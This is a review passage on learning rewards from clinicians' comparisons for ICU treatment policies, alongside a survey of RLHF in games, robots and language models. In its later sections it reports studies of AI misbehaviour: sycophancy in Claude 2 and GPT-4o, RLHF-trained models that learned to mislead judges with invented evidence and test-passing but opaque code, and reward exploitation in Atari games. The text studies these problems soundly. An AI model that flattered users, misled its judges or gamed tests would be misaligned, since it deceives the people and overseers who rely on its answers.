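Researchers cannot rank policies by scoring each one under its own reward. The highest possible return is 0 under the reward based on NEWS2 and +15 under a reward of ±15 for survival or death, so a policy trained on the second reward could score higher simply because of the scale. Rescaling doesn't help, because each policy has been trained to do well on its own reward, and the policy whose reward is easiest to satisfy will look the most successful.

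*medR* scores all policies with one additional reward, written by a separate language model, so the scores are at least on the same scale. The table gives the weighted importance sampling estimates with 95% intervals.

| Scored policy | Sepsis | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | −54.5 (−55.5 to −53.5) | −87.6 (−92.5 to −82.8) |
| Trained on death only | −45.3 (−46.5 to −44.0) | −35.0 (−51.3 to −17.4) |
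| Trained on changes in organ function | −13.1 (−14.0 to −12.2) | −39.0 (−51.8 to −26.1) |
| Trained on *medR*'s reward | −12.4 (−13.1 to −11.6) | −34.7 (−52.7 to −16.5) |

In dialysis, the data show no clear difference between the three trained policies. In sepsis, the *medR* policy's lead over the one trained on organ function is small, and the intervals overlap. The large lead over doctors is questionable. The best *medR* policy chose the same combined dose as the doctors at only 28% of survivors' time steps, so the estimate probably relies heavily on a few patients. A language model also wrote the reward used for scoring, so that reward may share the assumptions of the rewards being tested.

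A fairer test would score the policies with several rewards that reasonable clinicians might defend, including one fitted to comparisons not used in training. If the ranking changes with the reward, the evidence doesn't favour any one policy.

### Why patients who got the recommended treatment do better

Many studies also check whether patients did better when their doctors happened to follow the policy. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) discusses a recent example. VentPilot recommends ventilator settings and was trained on both recorded trajectories and intensivists' preferences. Patients whose care was closer to its advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in a Korean group of 283 and 3.1 more in a group of 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. As Nonalgorithmic points out, nobody had assigned these patients to treatment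 guided by VentPilot.

This kind of association can appear even when the advice is useless. Suppose a drug has no effect, and a policy recommends a low dose for everyone. Half the patients have mild cases, of whom 80% recover, and half have severe cases, of whom 40% recover. Doctors give the low dose to 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones. Then 72% of the patients whose treatment matched the policy recover, compared with 48% of the rest.

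If the records again place one patient in five in the wrong severity group, adjusting for severity still leaves about 18 of the 24 percentage points. Tan and colleagues related outcomes to how far treatment was from a policy's advice, which has the same problem, because doctors often depart from the usual dose for reasons that aren't in the records. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, a study of herbal prescriptions, concedes that patients treated in line with its policy may have had better care overall.

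The same confounding can mislead off-policy evaluation. Ji and colleagues note that, in sepsis research, a policy of never giving drugs has sometimes scored well compared with doctors' actual treatment.

### Letting clinicians inspect simulated patients

Ji and colleagues' method, trajectory inspection, lets clinicians look for such mistakes in individual cases. It requires a model that predicts how patients respond to treatment. The researchers start the model from a real patient's state, simulate the treatment that the policy recommends, and show clinicians the result alongside the real medical record. They select cases where errors are likely, either because the policy recommends much more aggressive treatment than doctors do or because the model predicts a surprisingly good outcome.

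They applied it to their copy of the AI Clinician, trained on data from 20,090 intensive-care admissions. One patient was recovering well from heart surgery, and her doctors had stopped or greatly reduced her fluids and vasopressors. The policy restarted both at higher doses, which could have filled her lungs with fluid. In two of five simulations, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving a vasopressor. The other patient had advanced lung cancer and died after choosing comfort care. All five simulations predicted that he would be alive after 90 days, although the policy included nothing to treat the cancer.

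Two cases are too few to show that a policy is flawed, so the researchers looked for the same patterns in the full dataset. In the 100 states where the recommended treatment was rarest, doctors had given it an average of 6.4 times per state. The usual treatment in 99 of those states included no vasopressor, but the policy recommended vasopressors in 87. Among simulated patients who left intensive care and survived, 53% were still on vasopressors at the end, compared with 5% of real patients.

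Part of the cause was a shortcut in preparing the data. The records stopped after 20 steps, and the program treated each patient's last recorded step as the end of the stay, even if the patient was still in intensive care. The model therefore learned that very sick patients often leave suddenly. Neither a better reward nor more comparisons would have corrected this.

A clinician who inspects trajectories can only notice what looks implausible. A policy that repeats a common mistake will look normal, and so will a model whose errors clinicians share. A planned study has a similar limit. Under the protocol for *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025), 350 intensive-care clinicians will each read nine cases and guess whether a treatment plan came from a program or from the patient's real doctors. If they can't tell, the researchers will treat the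 program as safe enough for further testing. But a program that merely imitates doctors would pass this test, and one that visibly improved on them might fail.

### Prospective trials

Only a prospective trial can show what happens when clinicians receive a policy's advice. Of the 50 studies from 2016 to 2026 that Frost and colleagues reviewed, three tested a policy in people, two used a simulator, and 45 relied entirely on old records. The three trials concerned insulin for type 2 diabetes, electrical brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and a digital treatment for incontinence after prostate surgery. The insulin study, *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, describes itself as a proof of concept, and the incontinence study was a pilot. Such trials can show that a program is workable but provide little evidence about rare harms. None of the three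 tested treatment for sepsis, the focus of much of the work on learned rewards.

Glucose control is a good place to start. A sensor measures the result within minutes, and most clinicians agree on the target range, so there is less need to learn a reward from comparisons. In sepsis, the outcome comes later and clinicians disagree about the right trade-offs.

Projections from old records are uncertain, as a study of vasopressin shows. According to *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, the 2025 OVISS study used reinforcement learning on records from more than 14,000 patients to find the best time to start the drug in septic shock. Following the learned rule was projected to cut the odds of death by 19% (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). The guide also gives an E-value of 1.46, meaning that an unmeasured factor could explain the whole association if it were linked to both treatment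 and death by a risk ratio of 1.46, which is not a strong link in intensive care.

*Septischer Schock* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, November 2026) reported that earlier use of vasopressin does not lower mortality in septic shock. This makes the projected 19% a weak basis for changing practice without a trial of the OVISS rule itself. The finding doesn't settle whether the rule works, because the rule sets a separate start time for each patient.

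### Signs that something has gone wrong

Several warning signs can appear before any patient is at risk:

- The patient's condition at hour 0 predicts clinicians' comparisons as well as the learned reward does.
- The reward's accuracy drops sharply with new judges or at a new hospital.
- The policy often recommends treatments that doctors gave to only a handful of similar patients.
- The learned reward keeps rising during training, but clinicians don't prefer the newer simulated trajectories.
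- The average score improves while the sickest patients do worse.
- A few patients carry most of the weight in the off-policy estimate.
- A policy of random doses or no treatment also appears to beat the doctors.
- Simulated patients recover implausibly fast or leave intensive care while still on vasopressors.
- Another reasonable reward puts the policies in a different order.

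## How the method has fared in games, robots and language models

Outside medicine, researchers can test a policy learned from comparisons by letting it play a game, control a robot or answer questions. They have done so since about 2011, and their results are more direct evidence of when the method works than results from medicine.

### From ranked actions to short video clips

*Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011) proposed one of the first methods, which learns a policy without a reward function. In a given state, the program simulates several trajectories from each possible action and compares them in pairs. If the trajectories that begin with action *a* win significantly more often than those that begin with *b*, the program records a preference for *a* in that state. It then trains a classifier to rank the actions in any state, adopts the top-ranked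 action as the new policy, and repeats the process.

One of the test problems was chemotherapy, in a simulator much like the one Xu and colleagues used ten years later. An earlier study had set the reward for a patient's death at −60, which the researchers considered arbitrary. They instead ranked survival above death and, between two survivors, preferred the one who did at least as well on both peak toxicity and final tumour size. If each survivor did better on one measure, or if both patients died, they treated the two courses as incomparable. Among 200 new simulated patients, the learned policy led to fewer deaths than constant or random doses did. Those are weak baselines, and the method requires a simulator that can restart a patient from the same state many times.

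In *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), a program shows an expert one trajectory at a time, and the expert says only whether it is better than the best one so far. On a 12-month version of the chemotherapy problem, the program needed about 15 answers to match inverse reinforcement learning, which had started from an expert's trajectory. This was an easy problem, because the "expert" answering was a formula that never made mistakes and two numbers described the patient's whole state.

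Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, extended the approach to neural networks and human judges. The policy acts in a simulator while people compare pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and a reward network fits all their answers so far using the Bradley–Terry model. The policy keeps training on the latest reward. The model assumes that judges answer at random 10% of the time, which is equivalent to a fixed error rate of ε = 5%.

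On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human answers were enough to nearly match a program trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 answers each gave mixed results. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's own score because the judges rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Q\*bert, the program never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, by answering the questions themselves for less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* puts the feedback for the backflip at 900 bits, or one bit per answer.

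The experiment most relevant to hospitals collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and the resulting reward captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The early clips showed only what an untrained program does, so nobody had judged the situations the trained program later reached. A policy learned offline from hospital records has the same problem if it departs from what doctors did.

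The study also compared fitting the reward from comparisons with fitting it from exact scores for each clip. Comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In Atari, neither was consistently better. The simulator supplied both the comparisons and the scores, so these results are evidence only about fitting. On which task people find easier, Christiano and colleagues report only their experience that people compare clips more consistently than they score them.

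The researchers also found that longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame. Judges needed some time to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain length their judging time grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time grew this way. A clinical panel could choose its segment length with a similar pilot test.

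### Ranked demonstrations and a surgical robot

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which needs no judges during training. It starts from a fixed set of trajectories ranked from worst to best, which is closer to what a hospital could provide. Hüyük and colleagues used T-REX as the single-reward method in their comparison with LORI.

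For most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues recorded 12 playthroughs by partly trained programs and ranked them by true score. Twelve playthroughs give only 66 pairs, so their method, T-REX, cuts them into fragments and assumes that a fragment from the higher-scoring playthrough is better. That fragment must also start at least as late as the other one, so that the end of a poor playthrough is never compared with the beginning of a good one. T-REX trains the reward on about 6,000 pairs of fragments, then uses that reward to train a new program for 50 million frames.

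| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. A hospital would likewise hope for a policy better than any of the care it learned from. But the Q\*bert program got its score by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations, and the learned reward predicted scores poorly in that game. The Hero program scored nothing. Researchers could tell which learned rewards had worked only by checking the game's own score, and a hospital has no equivalent. The assumption about fragments is also riskier in medicine, because a stay that ended well can include hours of poor treatment.

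T-REX tolerated some noise. On one simulated robot, it still performed well when about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. In a second test, online workers compared the Atari recordings, with six workers voting on each pair. The majority rankings were 63% to 88% accurate, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrations in five of the eight games.

In *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery*, Karimi, Ho and colleagues (2024) applied T-REX to a surgical robot that cuts tissue with an electrically heated tool. The robot had to find where a lifted flap of tissue was still attached. It couldn't see the attachment point directly, so it had to infer the location from the flap's shape, as recorded by a depth camera.

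In this study, a motion planner generated the trajectories, and a formula rather than a surgeon ranked them by how close the tool came to the attachment point. The researchers compared only trajectories that started from the same scene, so an easy scene couldn't make a trajectory look better. In simulation, the trained policy succeeded 80% of the time, compared with almost 90% for a policy trained on the formula itself. The first task took 815 comparisons, and a second task with two targets took 6,525.

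Karimi and colleagues then tried the policy on beef muscle, where it succeeded in five of seven trials, a result compatible with a true success rate of about 29% to 96%. In both failures the tool stopped just short of the target, and the camera images differed from the simulated ones used in training. Once the tool reached the target, a hand-written routine did the cutting. The study shows that a reward learned in simulation can carry over to real tissue, but leaves open whether surgeons' own rankings would be consistent enough to learn from.

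### Language models

For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the trajectory is a complete response. People compare responses to the same prompt.

Early work showed that even simple texts are hard to compare. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with one another on only about 60% of choices among four texts. They also warned against testing a model with the judges who trained it, because a good result shows only that the model has learned to satisfy those judges. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), paid judges agreed with one another on 72% of pairs. Taking the majority of three judges raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of pairs they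 had discussed.

Leaving out the judges who agreed least with the others did not improve the reward in that study. By contrast, Sylolypavan and colleagues usually got better models after dropping the intensive-care consultants whose ratings were hardest to reproduce. Filtering judges is therefore worth testing on each dataset rather than applying by default.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to general instructions. The result was InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They trained it in three steps:

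1. Forty contractors wrote examples of good responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several responses to each prompt, and a reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model.

Judges preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3. Judges who had not contributed training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. On tasks where the model should use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Both models are out of date, but the three steps became a common way to train assistants.

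Ouyang and colleagues write that their model learned the preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them, and not human values in general. A reward learned from one hospital's panel needs the same qualification.

### What made it work

| Setting | Who or what judged | Amount judged | Where the policy practised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots, 2017 | Mostly contractors | 700 pairs of clips per task | Simulator |
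| Atari, 2017 | Contractors | 5,500 pairs of clips per game | The game |
| Atari, T-REX | The game's score | Usually 12 ranked games | The game |
| Surgical robot | A formula | 815 to 6,525 pairs | Simulator |
| InstructGPT | 40 contractors | Rankings on 33,000 prompts | Its own new responses |
| Panel of five clinicians | Clinicians | About 400 pairs of segments | Old records only |

Labels were quick and cheap to collect in these studies. Judges took three to five seconds per pair of clips, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. If clinicians need three minutes per pair, 700 comparisons would take 35 hours and 5,500 would take 275, but the panel in the table has only 20 hours in total. Clinicians are also paid far more than the minimum wage.

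The programs could also generate new trajectories whenever the researchers wanted them. When a policy learned strange behaviour, judges could see it in the next batch of clips and mark it down. A hospital can do this only in a simulator, whose predictions may be wrong.

Finally, mistakes were easy to undo. Losing a game of Pong harms nobody, and a developer can withdraw a chatbot that does harm. OpenAI rolled back an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). A hospital can also withdraw a treatment policy, but it cannot take back the doses that patients have already received.

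### Do judges reward flattery?

The GPT-4o update was an extreme case of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users when they need correcting. Critics argue that learning from comparisons encourages sycophancy because people like to hear that they are right.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset to test whether judges prefer responses that match the user's beliefs. A language model described how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a logistic regression used those differences to predict the judges' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. The judges also favoured truthful responses.

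The researchers then tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false response higher 45% of the time. Human judges also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These judges didn't hold the misconceptions and couldn't look anything up, so their errors came from persuasion rather than flattery.

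Training on the reward had mixed effects on sycophancy. Two forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic before that stage. Picking the best of several responses with the same reward model reduced some forms. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier work often left unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both were responsible.

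Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) offer the most detailed reply in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They point out that agreeing with a user is often right, so a preference for agreement is a problem only when the user is wrong or the claim is doubtful. They had a language model grade how agreeable the responses were in three sets of human comparisons.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
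|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid judges) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (judges in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was weak overall and often strongest when the user was right. It also depended on who was judging and how. On false moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's users favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's judges slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

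People may not simply want flattery, but even a weak preference for it can matter after training. When the two responses in HH-RLHF differed in agreeableness, judges chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time. If agreeableness caused all of that preference, a Bradley–Terry model would give the more agreeable response a small bonus of about 0.35, which a policy can gain on every response.

### Can judges assess what they don't understand?

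A judge who can't tell whether a response is correct has to go by how correct it looks. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes this problem worse. In one task, a language model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, people had ten minutes to check a computer program.

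| Task and training reward | Wrong decisions by judges, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training barely improved the models' correctness, but people approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the first reward, judges accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after training, up from 41.0%. Although nobody had trained them to deceive, the models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read.

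These were small models, and three minutes is very little time for a long passage. More time, or help with checking the evidence, would probably reduce the effect. But there will always be some limit to what people can check, and tasks can become too hard for anyone to check. The programming result also doesn't depend on learning from human comparisons, because the training reward there was automatic. That result came from using an incomplete test as the target.

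### Which flaws can better methods fix?

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, catalogue these and many other flaws. They call a flaw tractable if better methods could fix it while still relying on human feedback, and fundamental if it needs another kind of safeguard. They class careless mistakes, a poor choice of judges and judges who see only part of the situation as tractable. The fundamental flaws include people's inability to judge difficult tasks well, how easily they can be misled, and the use of a single reward function for people with different values. Casper and colleagues conclude that developers should combine human feedback with other safeguards and disclose how they use it.

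Some of these flaws would be classified differently in medicine. A robotics lab can add a camera if judges can't see the robot's hand, but nobody can recover a patient's frailty from ten years ago if it wasn't recorded, so partial information is often a permanent limit for clinicians. Being misled is a smaller danger when the trajectories are records of ordinary care, because the treating doctors weren't choosing treatments to impress the clinicians who would later compare them.

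### Preferences or the standards of a role

A more basic objection is that preferences are the wrong thing to learn. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences don't capture the meaning of people's values, and that some values can't be traded off on a single scale. They also argue that knowing what a person prefers isn't enough to tell whether the person ought to act on that preference. They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, and that everyone affected should help negotiate those standards.

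Medicine already has such standards. A doctor must respect a competent patient's refusal of treatment, even if the patient dies. Ji and colleagues describe a patient with lung cancer who chose comfort care and died. That may have been the right treatment, but any reward that puts survival first would score it as a failure. If clinicians see only lactate and organ scores, their comparisons can't reflect this standard either.

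The objection still allows some comparisons. A panel could judge which patient's care better met the standards of the profession if the record included the patient's wishes. Comparing cases is also one way to work out what clinicians mean by a written standard such as "Give adequate fluid", which doesn't specify whether 200 ml was enough for Patient A. But a duty that should never give way, such as respecting a refusal, is safer as a hard limit on the policy than as one more term in a sum.

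The problem of values that don't fit on one scale also has a mathematical form. Christiano and colleagues let judges answer that two clips were incomparable, but then dropped those answers from the data. Drago, Mussi and Metelli, in *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, keep them, as Cheng and colleagues' chemotherapy rule had done. They give each trajectory several scores, and one trajectory is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on every score:

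$$B \preceq A \iff u_i(B) \le u_i(A) \ \text{ for every } i$$

For example, suppose a clinician can't choose between a patient who goes home on dialysis and one who goes home with memory loss, but ranks both below a full recovery. Scores of (1, 2) for the first patient, (2, 1) for the second and (3, 3) for the full recovery represent these preferences exactly. A single score would have to rank one of the first two patients above the other or make them equal, and the clinician did neither.

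The drawback is that several policies may be best, each for a different balance of scores, so someone still has to choose among them. Finding the smallest number of scores that fits a set of preferences is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast for every large problem. Drago and colleagues therefore offer a faster method that may use more scores than necessary. They also show how to approximate such scores with rewards for single steps, though this introduces some error into the resulting policy.

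### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. Some developers have long replaced part of this human feedback with judgments by another model, guided by written principles. Claude 2's reward model learned helpfulness from people and harmlessness from AI judgments. Where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, developers can reward correct results directly. DeepSeek mainly used this method to teach its R1 model, released in January 2025, to reason, and later used reward models of human preferences for general helpfulness and safety. Shen and colleagues' *MedGuideX* applies the idea of checkable answers to medicine by rewarding answers that match a guideline's rules.

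A third approach is a rubric, a written list of criteria that a language model uses to grade each response. Rubrics make the standard visible, but their wording can reintroduce the problems of human judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour agreement. They trained a small model on rubrics that emphasised these values, and on matching rubrics that played them down. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised the values. Emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. The experiment shows that a rubric's wording can cause sycophancy, but not how often this happens in commercial products.

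Some sycophancy arises after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Improving the comparisons used for training would not necessarily prevent this.

Leading developers don't publish the full mix of rewards used to train their current models, so outsiders can't say how much of the training still depends on human comparisons. People remain useful for judging qualities that can't be checked against a correct answer, such as tone or the balance of an explanation. They also rank competing models by voting on Chatbot Arena, and they check automated judges. Before using their grader, Bhattacharjee and colleagues labelled 299 responses by hand and found that the grader matched their majority view on 92% of them.

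Medicine could divide the work in a similar way. A computer can check whether a dose exceeded a limit, and a written rubric can cover whether the team reassessed the patient after giving fluid. Clinicians would then need to compare trajectories only for the trade-offs that neither method can settle.

### Which criticisms apply to clinicians' comparisons?

Flattery is a smaller problem with clinical records, because clinicians are comparing measurements such as lactate values, not replies that might agree with them. They may still favour treatment that resembles their own, which has a similar effect on the reward. Flattery becomes a larger problem again if a program explains its recommendations in words, since a fluent explanation can lead clinicians to approve a poor dose.

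Persuasive errors are also less of a danger while the panel judges real patients' treatment than once it compares simulated courses produced by the trained policy. That policy has learned to produce whatever scored well with the panel, so its mistakes will tend to be ones the panel doesn't notice. Refitting the reward to fresh comparisons corrected the Pong program because anyone could see that it wasn't scoring, but it may not correct a vasopressor dose whose harm appears only a week later.

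Other criticisms apply to clinicians about as much as to other judges, though expertise should reduce plain mistakes. A single reward has to represent people who disagree, it is distorted by facts that the judges know but the record omits, and a policy will exploit its errors.

People's inability to judge difficult cases is a more serious problem in medicine. Wen and colleagues could measure how often people were fooled because each question had a known answer and each program had a full set of tests. Nobody knows how Patient B would have fared with less fluid, so a panel that is wrong about fluid may never find out. Errors are also harder to find because comparisons are expensive and fresh trajectories are lacking, and patients could be harmed if the policy is used before anyone finds them.

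The objection about professional standards is also stronger in medicine, because clinicians have duties that don't depend on their preferences. A panel's answers show what its members favoured in the cases they saw, but a hospital would still have to decide whether a policy trained on those answers meets the hospital's duties to patients.
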